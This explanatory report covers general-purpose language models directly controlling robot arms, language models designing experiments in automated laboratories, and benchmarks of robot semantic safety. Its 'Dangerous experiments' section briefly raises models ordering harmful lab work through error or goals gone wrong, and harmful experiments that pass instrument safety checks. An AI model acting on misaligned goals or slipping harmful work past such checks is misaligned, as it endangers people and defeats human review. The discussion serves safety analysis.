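In July 2026, language models that controlled a robot arm directly in Anthropic's tests completed at most 5.5% of their tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September. Outside researchers soon used it to choose positions for robot grippers, and on one large benchmark it beat every model built for robots. The researchers had not fine-tuned it for this work, but they couldn't rule out that OpenAI's training data included material about the tests.

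A system of this kind is called a *robot-use agent*. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain the name in *JustRUA* by analogy with computer-use agents, which look at a screen and decide where to click.

### One turn at the controls

The largest published test of Astra as a direct controller used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not allow a trained controller between the language model and the arms, or any change to the model's weights.

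Each attempt starts with a text that gives the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, and facts about the robot, such as its reach. At every turn, the model receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives seven numbers for each gripper: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open.

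The model returns new values for any of these numbers and a short explanation. To lower the right gripper onto a pair of scissors, it may need to change only the height. It has no depth measurements, so it must estimate from the images how far down the scissors are.

Fixed software then checks the target, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, plans a path and sends it to the arm at 25 steps a second. If the arm can't reach the target, the software returns an error and the arm doesn't move. Otherwise, the next turn begins with new images and a line of text giving how far the gripper missed the target, for example 20 millimetres.

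The model keeps the text of all earlier turns but only the two most recent sets of images. It has 100 turns and a limited number of movement steps. A long reach uses more steps than a small correction, so a model that approaches an object in stages can still run out of steps.

### Good at understanding, poor at precision

Astra completed 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard, scored 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same interface, and DeepSeek-Flash, another general model, scored 1.92% in a shorter test.

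RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five groups and gives each group equal weight in the average. The table shows success rates.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |

DM0.5 was ahead in three of the five groups. Astra's overall lead depends on the Open group, which includes tasks such as stacking blocks in an order described in words. RoboDojo has no training demonstrations for these tasks, so specialised policies had little to learn from. Without this group, DM0.5 would have led 23.7% to 20.4%.

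The differences between individual tasks are even larger. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number 60% of the time, while the best specialised policy managed 4.7%. But it never finished putting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59.3% of trials. Astra also failed all 50 trials of a mahjong-tile task, while the specialised model GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 90%. In one recorded episode, however, Astra did choose the tile that matched the opponent's play.

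The comparison slightly favours the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave them a description of each task and its scoring stages. The specialised policies, whose results came from the leaderboard, had no such text. Astra and GPT-5.5 both had it, so it can't explain the gap between them.

Astra could also correct some of its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object and interfered with its images or movements. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the images upside down, in three when they shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres in a random direction, and in four when they reversed the coordinate axes. In one of the reversed-axis runs, the model looked through the wrist camera, noted that it had confused forward with backward, then changed course and picked up the scissors. It may have had a hint, since the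 description of its controls included the reversed limits.

### The model's share and the harness's

The GPT-5.5 result isolates the model's contribution. With the same software around it, the newer model succeeded about 25 times as often.

Wang and colleagues instead kept GPT-6 Astra and changed the harness, starting from the one Zhang and colleagues had used. They ran 111 episodes covering all 42 tasks and compared the harnesses by their RoboDojo score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for unfinished work. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

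| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 |
| Stops each movement after at most 0.8 seconds | 38.0 |
| Reports finger positions and grip forces | 39.8 |
| Adds depth images estimated from the colour images | 42.4 |
| Lets the model calculate coordinates in code, with no turn limit | 50.3 |

Stopping movements early helped because the path planner occasionally sent the arm on a wild swing across the table, and the original harness let the swing finish before sending the model another image. The grip readings showed whether the fingers had closed on an object or on air. The original harness had only repeated the gripper opening that the model had commanded.

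The depth images came from a separate neural network whose estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but they still reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. The network usually got the order of near and far surfaces right, which seems to have been enough for Astra. In July, Anthropic had found in tests that depth maps hardly helped the models of the time.

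For the last change, the model wrote short programs that calculated an object's position from its location in the camera images. Wang and colleagues removed the 100-turn limit at the same time, so some of the final gain may come from the extra turns. They also ran each version only once, so a small difference, such as the one between 38.0 and 39.8, could be chance. The overall gain of more than 20 points is much less likely to be chance.

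The changes roughly doubled Astra's success rate, from 22.5% to 43.3%. Its score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1, above DM0.5's 24.8. Much of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found therefore came from the harness. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5, though, and the better harness may do little for a model that can hardly control the arm at all.

More elaborate aids often did not help. The model did no better with ready-made commands such as "pick" or "hand over", and marking possible grasp points on the images lowered the score or left it about the same. These additions made every turn longer, although the model needed them only occasionally.

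The form of the information Astra receives also affects its performance. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on tasks that depend on touch. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone. Adding images from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and giving the forces as numbers in text raised it to 50%.

In Robocurve's trials on real arms, the harness software also made a large difference. Astra succeeded in 97% of attempts with one harness and 66% with another. A headline about the model would probably leave out the harness.

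### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on twelve benchmarks and raised its success rate on RoboDojo to 81.9%. They let the model study recordings of successful attempts beforehand and allowed each episode up to ten times the normal number of movement steps.

Astra prepared for the tasks through a form of in-context learning. For each of 34 tasks, it studied ten recordings and wrote a package of notes, reference movements, images and small programs for its own use. The package also listed ways to check whether a step had worked and what to do if it hadn't. The researchers then froze the package and started each test episode in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier episodes. The eight Open tasks have no recordings of their own, so Astra studied recordings from the other task groups.

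The table compares these results with Awomo-0.5, the best specialised model on RoboDojo by October 12.

| Task group | Awomo-0.5 | Astra with demonstrations, normal steps | Astra with demonstrations, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.9% | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 33.5% | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| Long-horizon | 26.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 41.2% | 70.0% | 96.7% |
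| Open | 22.9% | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| All 42 tasks | 30.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |

The extra steps account for most of the rise. At the normal step limit, Astra with demonstrations was slightly behind Awomo-0.5, but the difference is too small to rank them with only five episodes per task. Zhou and colleagues also gave Astra demonstrations and reached a similar 26.92% on RoboDojo. Specialised models had improved quickly on the Open tasks, where DM0.5 had succeeded only 2.1% of the time a month earlier.

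Extra steps improved precision the most because the model could keep correcting a near miss. It never placed a plug in a socket in Zhang and colleagues' 50 trials, but succeeded in all five of Cai and colleagues' longer episodes.

Demonstrations can help or hurt the model, depending on how they are presented. When Zhang and colleagues showed it one example from another layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with text. It may have copied positions that no longer fitted the scene. On another benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that showing the first and last frames of a recording lowered success from 64% to 46%, while combining video frames, written steps and recorded movements raised it to 86%. Wang and colleagues saw no clear gain from either images or text. In Cai and colleagues' direct-control tests, studying ten recordings and writing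 a package raised the average across the five groups from 15.6% to 29.7%.

Astra did better than the best published system on most of the other eleven benchmarks, even at the normal step limit. On DexJoCo, which tests robot hands, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, against 40.3% for the best specialised model. Long routes through buildings remained hard. On one benchmark that tests them, it scored only 28.9% with the extended limit, because it lost its place in a sequence of goals.

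### Why the gain shrinks on real robots

The simulator stops the clock while the model works out its next move. RoboDojo's normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of arm movement, but the average episode took 55 minutes of computing. With the extended limit, the average was more than three and a half hours. A company might accept that delay for a rare job in an empty laboratory, but not for a tray that has to reach a production line within a minute.

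Failures are also harmless in a simulator. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an attempt succeeds 27.6% of the time, as in the normal-limit test, and that a robot can make up to ten attempts. If it can always try again after a failure, then

p(success within ten attempts) = 1 − 0.724¹⁰ ≈ 96%

If half of all failures end the trial, because a part falls to the floor or the safety system stops the arm, the chance of success drops to about 43%. The actual success rate of 81.9% is below 96%, partly because spilled liquid doesn't go back into the cup, even in simulation.

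Cai and colleagues encountered these limits on eight real robots. A robot hand stalled under load during repeated grasps and reached 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. Another robot was collecting flowers, and both of its trials ended when its torso overheated. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one arm ended in a collision fault that the model could not recover from.

The real robots also received no demonstrations, only written information from people. That information could determine whether they succeeded. One pair of robot hands failed all three grasps without human-written scripts and succeeded in all three with them.

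Success varied greatly by task. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, and found objects around a room in nine of 23. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. In the simulator, added steps and demonstrations had raised its success at this kind of task from zero to five out of five, so they can hide a weakness that matters on a real arm.

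Other results on real hardware range from almost complete failure to Robocurve's 97%. Zhou and colleagues measured a 40% success rate across their tasks. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials after unsafe movements damaged equipment, and only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success. These figures come from different robots and tasks, and the 33 trials are a selected sample, so the results can't be averaged into one success rate for Astra. They do show why success on a few chosen objects is weak evidence that Astra will succeed at a different job.

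Some of Astra's behaviour on real robots was still impressive. When it was putting a flower into a vase, holding the stem with one arm left that arm's camera without a view of the opening. Astra moved its free arm until the other wrist camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. People who steer robots usually watch the scene directly and rarely move a camera to get a better view, so recordings of them contain few examples of this behaviour to copy.

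### Humanoids

A humanoid also has to be kept upright, and Cai and colleagues used existing motion-control software to do this on a Unitree G1. Astra set the robot's arm positions to move an object, succeeding in two of three trials, and its walking speeds to reach a target, succeeding in all three. Choosing what to do took about 90% of each run, and a single trial with an object took more than an hour.

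Astra did much better on SIMPLE, a simulated benchmark in which humanoids walk and handle objects. With demonstrations, it succeeded in 96.3% of episodes at the normal step limit, against 92.5% for the best specialised model. Cai and colleagues also tested it without demonstrations on four of the tasks, where its success rate fell from 90.8% to 70.8%. Existing controllers again carried out the movements. The simulator paused while Astra worked out each one, so these rates don't reflect the delays that made the trials on the G1 so long.

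### What a trial costs

In one comparison, a trial with a general-purpose model cost $9.46 and took 6 minutes, while one with a specialised model cost $0.15 and took 1.4 minutes. The general-purpose model cost about 63 times as much per trial and took about four times as long. In an hour of continuous work, the general-purpose model would make 10 attempts for about $95, and the specialised model would make about 43 for $6.40.

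A fair comparison also has to include failures. The cost of one success is

cost per success = cost per trial / success rate

If the general model succeeds 90% of the time and the specialised one only 10%, a success costs $10.51 with the general model and $1.50 with the specialised one. The specialised model is still cheaper, but it takes 14 minutes per success instead of under 7, and someone has to clear up nine failures for every success. If each failure takes an employee a minute, the saving could disappear.

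A specialised model also needs training before its first trial. At Robotic Learning's price of about $118 an hour, 50 hours of recordings would cost $5,900. The specialised model saves $9.31 per trial, so if both models succeed equally often, it would recover this cost after about 634 trials. The general model would take 63 hours to run that many trials. These figures leave out engineers and computing, which could raise the training cost several times over, but a factory that repeats one task all year would still recover it.

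For a job done only twenty times, the general model would cost about $189, less than two hours of robot data would cost, and it would be ready on the first day. Its price would have to halve about six times to match the specialised model's cost per trial.

Harder tasks cost more. Computing for Wang and colleagues' best harness cost $12.53 per episode. Cai and colleagues' average RoboDojo episode cost about $12 at the normal limit and $39 at the extended one, excluding preparation, by their rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens.

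### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Phillip Isola argues for robot-use agents largely because they could spread quickly, since a connected robot needs only new software. Its owner doesn't have to collect recordings for each new body, and every connected robot can use a better model the day it comes out. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra shows how much one such upgrade can bring. Cai and colleagues also used the same model on robots ranging from single arms to a humanoid, which would be difficult with a policy trained on one machine.

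The first argument against replacement is speed. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Cai and colleagues had Astra watch an egg and turn off the burner once the egg had set. Astra made the right decision, but it turned off the burner about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg had charred. A faster model would reduce this delay, but it would need to respond in milliseconds rather than seconds to catch a falling cup or keep a humanoid balanced.

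Size is a related obstacle. A frontier model has to run in a data centre, and a version small enough to run on the robot might lose some of the broad knowledge that makes it useful.

The objection about precision is the least settled. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark with instructions that are easy to understand but tasks that require the gripper to move and turn at the same time without hitting anything. Astra's success rate was 11.1% without demonstrations, but better harnesses and more steps greatly improved its precision in simulation. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing depth and touch data, which a developer can add. Others may come from a poor understanding of how objects behave on contact, which is harder to fix from outside the model.

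An intermediate option is to have a slow general model supervise a fast controller. Cai and colleagues tested this on RoboDojo with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The rates below are averages over the five task groups.

| Who controls the arm | Success rate | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none from Astra |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
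| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra checks each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Astra checks four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra has demonstrations and checks π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

When Astra only set goals, π0.5 often couldn't carry them out. Performance improved when Astra could accept, change or reject π0.5's proposed movements before the arm made them. The best pairing of the two without demonstrations did 18.9 percentage points better than π0.5 alone and 10.2 points better than Astra alone.

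In Anthropic's July tests, supervision by language models made a VLA worse at familiar tasks, probably because the language models were far worse at them than the VLA. Astra was more than twice as successful as π0.5, but a factory whose specialised model already succeeds 99% of the time would gain little from having Astra review every movement, and might lose some reliability. It could instead call on Astra only after the specialised model gets stuck, which would also save most of the tokens.

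A general model can also write the fast controller. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra for a program to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a simulated piano with two robot hands. The program sent commands to the fingers 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could have chosen them one by one. After 33 tries in 34 minutes, the program scored 0.902 on a scale where 1 means every note is right, slightly higher than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 0.886. When the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones without letting Astra revise the program, the score fell to 0.683.

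## A language model running experiments in an automated laboratory

GPT-6 Astra is too slow to control a robot arm on a production line, but a model's slowness hardly matters in a biology laboratory, where one reaction can take 20 hours. In February 2026, OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, an older general-purpose model, had designed six rounds of experiments for Ginkgo's robots and found a cheaper way to make a protein.

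Researchers call a laboratory *self-driving*, or autonomous, when software uses the results so far to choose the next experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the growing use of language models as an interface to a laboratory's software and protocols. These models reduce the need for single-task software, but their mistakes are more serious here than in a chat because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

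### One round of experiments

*Cell-free protein synthesis* makes proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and collect the fluid, called lysate, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts, an energy source and a buffer to control acidity. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

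In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for mixtures that make a standard test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows green under blue light, so a machine can measure the amount from the brightness.

GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. A plate has 384 small wells, enough for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls and known amounts of the protein for comparison. The model wrote each design as a structured file listing the ingredients and their volumes. A program then checked that the ingredients were in stock, the dispensers could deliver the volumes and the controls were in place. Because some designs failed this check, the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as needed.

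Ginkgo's software turned each accepted file into instructions for the machines. Every dispenser, incubator and plate reader has its own cart with a robot arm, and a track carries the plates between carts. WKNO's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) compares the track to an oversized toy train set. The plates usually spent 20 hours at 30 °C before a reader measured their brightness. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry with its analysis and new hypotheses, and designed the next plates.

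GPT-5 decided only what went into the wells. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, and the model never moved a robot arm. Choosing the contents of wells is far easier for a language model than choosing gripper positions, as Astra had to.

### Why a slow model is fast enough

A plate in an incubator can wait for a model to respond, unlike a moving robot, which might fall over or hit something. If GPT-5 spent an hour on one design, it would add only 5% to a 20-hour incubation, and the robots could process other plates in the meantime. Queues for the machines caused longer delays, keeping some plates in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

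Structured commands also let software catch many errors before a machine moves. Ginkgo's check could only establish that a plate was possible to make, so designs that weren't worth making could still pass. Smith and colleagues found two fundamentally flawed designs among the 480 plates they ran. In one, GPT-5 tried to reduce a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up too full. The team added a rule against this. In the other, the model divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and the wells contained only two sugars and made no protein. The error rate of 0.4% excludes designs that the check rejected.

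Automatic measurement completes the loop. The plate reader returns a number for every well, so nobody has to interpret an image or judge whether the experiment worked. This is partly because the test protein, unlike most proteins, glows.

### Six rounds in six months

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its own knowledge, with no data |
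| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, more detailed data, the paper with the previous record, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as in round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for these rounds, but their counts for each round add up to 28,008. Elsewhere they give 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). They don't explain the difference.

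Performance jumped in round 3, when the model gained access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. OpenAI's announcement emphasises this access, but Ginkgo's staff had also just switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. Because these changes came together, the results can't show how much each one helped.

There is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful knowledge of its own. Before it had the paper with the previous record, it identified one group of energy-carrying molecules that dominated the ingredient costs and suggested cheaper substitutes. Several of these substitutes, including ribose and potassium phosphate, were also important in the record mixture.

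### Where the 40% saving came from

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram. The previous best, which a group led by other researchers had published in August 2025, cost $698. The cost per gram depends on the price of the mixture and on how much protein it yields:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The older mixture cost $1,676 per litre and yielded about 2.4 grams of protein. The new one yielded 3.04 grams, so for a 40% saving per gram it must have cost about $1,283 per litre. That makes it 23% cheaper per litre, with a 27% higher yield.

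Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the older mixture's cost. The new mixture contains less of both, with 25% lysate instead of 30% and a little over half as much DNA. These amounts were the standard settings at Ginkgo, where a dispenser adds the same volume to every well, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen them. Going by the published ingredient costs, the substances GPT-5 could vary account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre.

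The model's main achievement was therefore to get more protein out of less lysate. Cheap additions such as extra buffer helped. In round 4, mixtures with a large extra dose had a median yield of 0.177 grams per litre, compared with 0.057 for those with none. Ginkgo's better lysate probably raised the yield as well. Smith and colleagues took the older mixture's yield from the earlier publication, so testing both mixtures with the same lysate would give a fairer comparison. They also didn't test a conventional optimisation program on the same robots, which would have shown whether the search needed a language model.

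The record comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand. The reaction needs oxygen, and tubes let in more of it than the robots' plates. In a 384-well plate, the same mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, or about $4,400 per gram. Another of GPT-5's mixtures cost slightly more in tubes, at $430 per gram, but yielded 0.72 grams per litre in plates, or about $1,800 per gram. This second mixture is more useful for a laboratory that plans to use robots, although its yield varied widely between copies.

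Smith and colleagues also tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins. They detected nine, but only six at levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain. A mixture tuned to one protein may need more work before it suits another.

### What people still did

Smith and colleagues say that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. This work was substantial, and they credit eight people with preparing lysate, eight with loading and unloading the machines or doing manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely.

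People also solved problems that the model could only point out. GPT-5's first notebook entries flagged large differences between copies of the same mixture, often exceeding 40%. Staff found that some solutions were too concentrated to dispense accurately and others were forming solids. After they changed the solutions, typical variation fell to 17%. They also bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, except for most of the enzymes, which they couldn't find for sale.

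Ginkgo's automated laboratory already does commercial work for pharmaceutical, agricultural and government customers, but using a language model to choose the experiments was a research project. Ginkgo's founders Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty told WKNO that people still need to provide the right questions and constraints.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. It became famous in late 2023 for discoveries that did not hold up. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The lab ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

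The team used databases, including one from Google DeepMind, to choose target materials that calculations predicted to be stable. Specialised models trained on about 33,000 published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures by analogy with similar materials. None of these models was a general-purpose chatbot. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If software found that less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to choose a new recipe.

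Identifying the product was much harder than measuring a glow. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software calculates the pattern an assumed structure would produce, then adjusts the details of that structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match shows only that the structure is possible, because another structure, or a mixture of known materials, may match just as well.

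*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 materials claimed as successes, including two that had needed human help. It concluded that none was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

The most common problem was disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly arranged positions. In a real powder, the metals often share the same positions at random, and this disordered material may have been known for decades. The database of predictions contained only ordered crystals, so a known material could look new. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two thirds of the claimed successes. They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out known materials that could form from the same ingredients.

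Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he gave further evidence that the samples had the right composition but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later repeated the analysis by hand. In *Author Correction*, they upheld 36 of the 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They dropped another material because the training data had included it by mistake. They also withdrew the claim of novelty, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports a success rate of 63%, or 36 of 57.

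The correction settles the question of novelty, but not whether the A-Lab made its targets. The A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success and maintains that the X-ray data for all 36 fit well only if the target is present. Leeman and colleagues found that known materials explained many of the same patterns as well or better.

### Checking results automatically

A false success did more harm in the A-Lab than a false failure, because the laboratory stopped working on a target once it recorded a success, and the wrong answer stayed in the results. A false failure led it to try another recipe, which wasted some time.

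The software that checked the products relied on the same calculated structures as the software that chose the targets. If the calculation wrongly predicted an ordered crystal, the checking software looked for an ordered crystal too. An independent measurement, such as electron microscopy, would have been more likely to expose the error.

Ginkgo's measurement was more independent, because every plate included known amounts of the purified protein. But the best of thousands of noisy results is likely to be an overestimate. With a variation of 17% between copies, the average of four copies is uncertain by about 8.5%. Among almost 30,000 mixtures, the largest overestimate should be about four times that. Even if all the mixtures were equally good, the one with the highest average would look about a third better than the rest. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by testing the best mixtures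 again.

### Newer models at the bench

In a later project, the model also chose the research question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked with an automated laboratory and Maria, a chemistry agent from the company Molecule.one. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 picked a reaction that chemists use to join parts of drug-like molecules but struggle to run reliably. It suggested that a mild oxidant would increase the yield and reduce unwanted products.

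Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. These repeats make the result more convincing because they don't depend on the robots or Maria's analysis. People still wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures and approved the experiments.

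Several companies now want to run such loops on a large scale. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs are building self-driving laboratories, and that Radical AI, where Ceder is chief science officer, can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day. Given what happened with the A-Lab, the number of samples a day is less informative than how many of the analyses an outside expert would confirm.

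Connecting laboratory instruments can take months. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a standard that gives different devices a common set of commands. Each device also has a file listing what it can measure, what a model can adjust and which safety limits apply. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to connect a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras in eight hours. Claude Opus 4.8 then ran a series of dilutions. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*, it judged its first result inadequate, changed the procedure and passed the quality threshold on the second attempt without human help.

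A slow model can also write software for work that needs quick reactions. Engineers at QuEra, a quantum computing company, had spent months on a program that took 150 seconds to return a laser to its correct setting and worked 58% of the time. Four copies of Claude rewrote it overnight. The new version took six seconds and worked in 99.3% of 700 test runs.

The models can still fail at physical problems. At the drug company Genentech, Claude tried to clear bubbles from a liquid-handling machine by repeating the same software command until a person explained that the fault wasn't in the code. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, checks its instructions against a list before sending them to a robot. Its instructions loaded correctly every time for four of five test experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two of the five, according to R&D World's *PNNL's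 self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

### Dangerous experiments

The methods that speed up work on medicines could also help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. Such a project takes practical laboratory skill and a lot of troubleshooting as well as written instructions. A model that can operate instruments and learn from failed experiments could supply some of that skill to someone who lacks it. A model could also order harmful work without anyone intending it, through an error or because its own goals have gone wrong.

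OpenAI acknowledges that the Ginkgo results may matter for biosecurity, since they show a model improving laboratory procedures. The company assesses this risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The experiment is limited evidence of the danger because GPT-5 improved a harmless, well-studied process, and skilled staff prepared the materials and fixed practical problems.

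A laboratory can reduce the risk by restricting which experiments a model may order. GPT-5 could use only listed ingredients in a fixed procedure, and people decided whether to buy anything new. The A-Lab's designers excluded toxic and radioactive elements from its targets. They also put its machines on a local network and connected only the control computer to the internet.

Technical checks protect less well against misuse than against accidents. The program at Ginkgo tested whether the robots could make a plate but could not assess what the plate was for. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, researchers deliberately introduced six faults, and the Model Hardware Standard blocked them all before any hardware moved. That is good evidence that it can prevent equipment accidents. But a harmful experiment could consist entirely of commands within each instrument's safety limits, so someone also has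 to review the materials and the purpose.

AI companies add safeguards to the models themselves. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and concluded that it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases of people using Claude for biological research with both beneficial and harmful applications. It has since tightened its controls and begun verifying life scientists, according to Multiplayer.it's *Anthropic apre un laboratorio biologico*.

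Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that Anthropic has its own biology laboratory near San Francisco. According to The Insider's *Anthropic открыла собственную биолабораторию и хочет научить Claude управлять роботами*, one of Reuters' sources said the company wants Claude to direct laboratory robots with little human intervention, while Anthropic maintains that human control is necessary for safety. Human review was practical at the scale of the Ginkgo project, which averaged fewer than three plates a day. At several hundred plates a day, reviewers would have to rely on software to choose which designs to review.

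## Testing whether robots avoid and refuse dangerous actions

In an automated laboratory, people can usually stay out of the machines' way, but a robot that brings someone a hot coffee has to come close. It can hurt people in three ways. It may spill the coffee because its grip is poor. It may hold the cup securely but hand it to a small child because it doesn't recognise the danger. Or it may pour the coffee over someone because a person told it to.

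These failures need different remedies. Better hands and faster controllers reduce spills, but they make a robot that obeys harmful orders more dangerous, because it will complete more of them. Test scores often combine all three kinds of failure. The best model in ResponsibleRobotBench, a test with hazards such as fires and electrical faults, completed 64% of tasks safely, according to Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*. The other 36% could include both tasks in which the robot started a fire and tasks in which it only dropped a sponge.

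### Google's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests mainly measure judgement. The original set, from March 2025, tests whether a model can tell if an instruction is acceptable in a particular scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* calls this *semantic safety*, to distinguish it from the older problem of avoiding collisions.

Google's software library TensorFlow hosts parts of the set. For one part, with 50 examples, the researchers altered real images from robot recordings to add something undesirable, then paired them with acceptable and unacceptable instructions. For another, with 59 examples, people staged the scenes and wrote instructions that can't be judged without the image, according to TensorFlow. "Put this in the microwave", for instance, is fine for a bowl of soup but not for a metal tin.

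The score is the share of answers that match people's judgement. The best result was 84.3%, according to Failure-First, a site about AI failures. The remaining errors are probably concentrated in ambiguous cases, according to the site. The researchers also used hospital injury reports, which tie the test to real accidents.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. In one, the model estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. Another gives the model the limits of a particular robot, such as the heaviest load it may lift, and counts how often its answers break them. The third uses videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and the model has to name the risk and the last moment at which someone could still intervene. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model identifies a coming electric shock and puts that moment at 3.5 seconds.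 If the model took five seconds to respond, its answer could be marked correct but come too late to prevent the shock.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes the test. *ARC* (2026) reports that when models had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together, every major model broke the limits at least 30% of the time. These models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

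ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests a planner that directs a VLA. According to Google, the planner has to enforce safety limits, monitor the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible and ask a person when it is unsure. For example, if someone orders a robot to move a box too heavy for its arms, the planner should not pass the order to the VLA.

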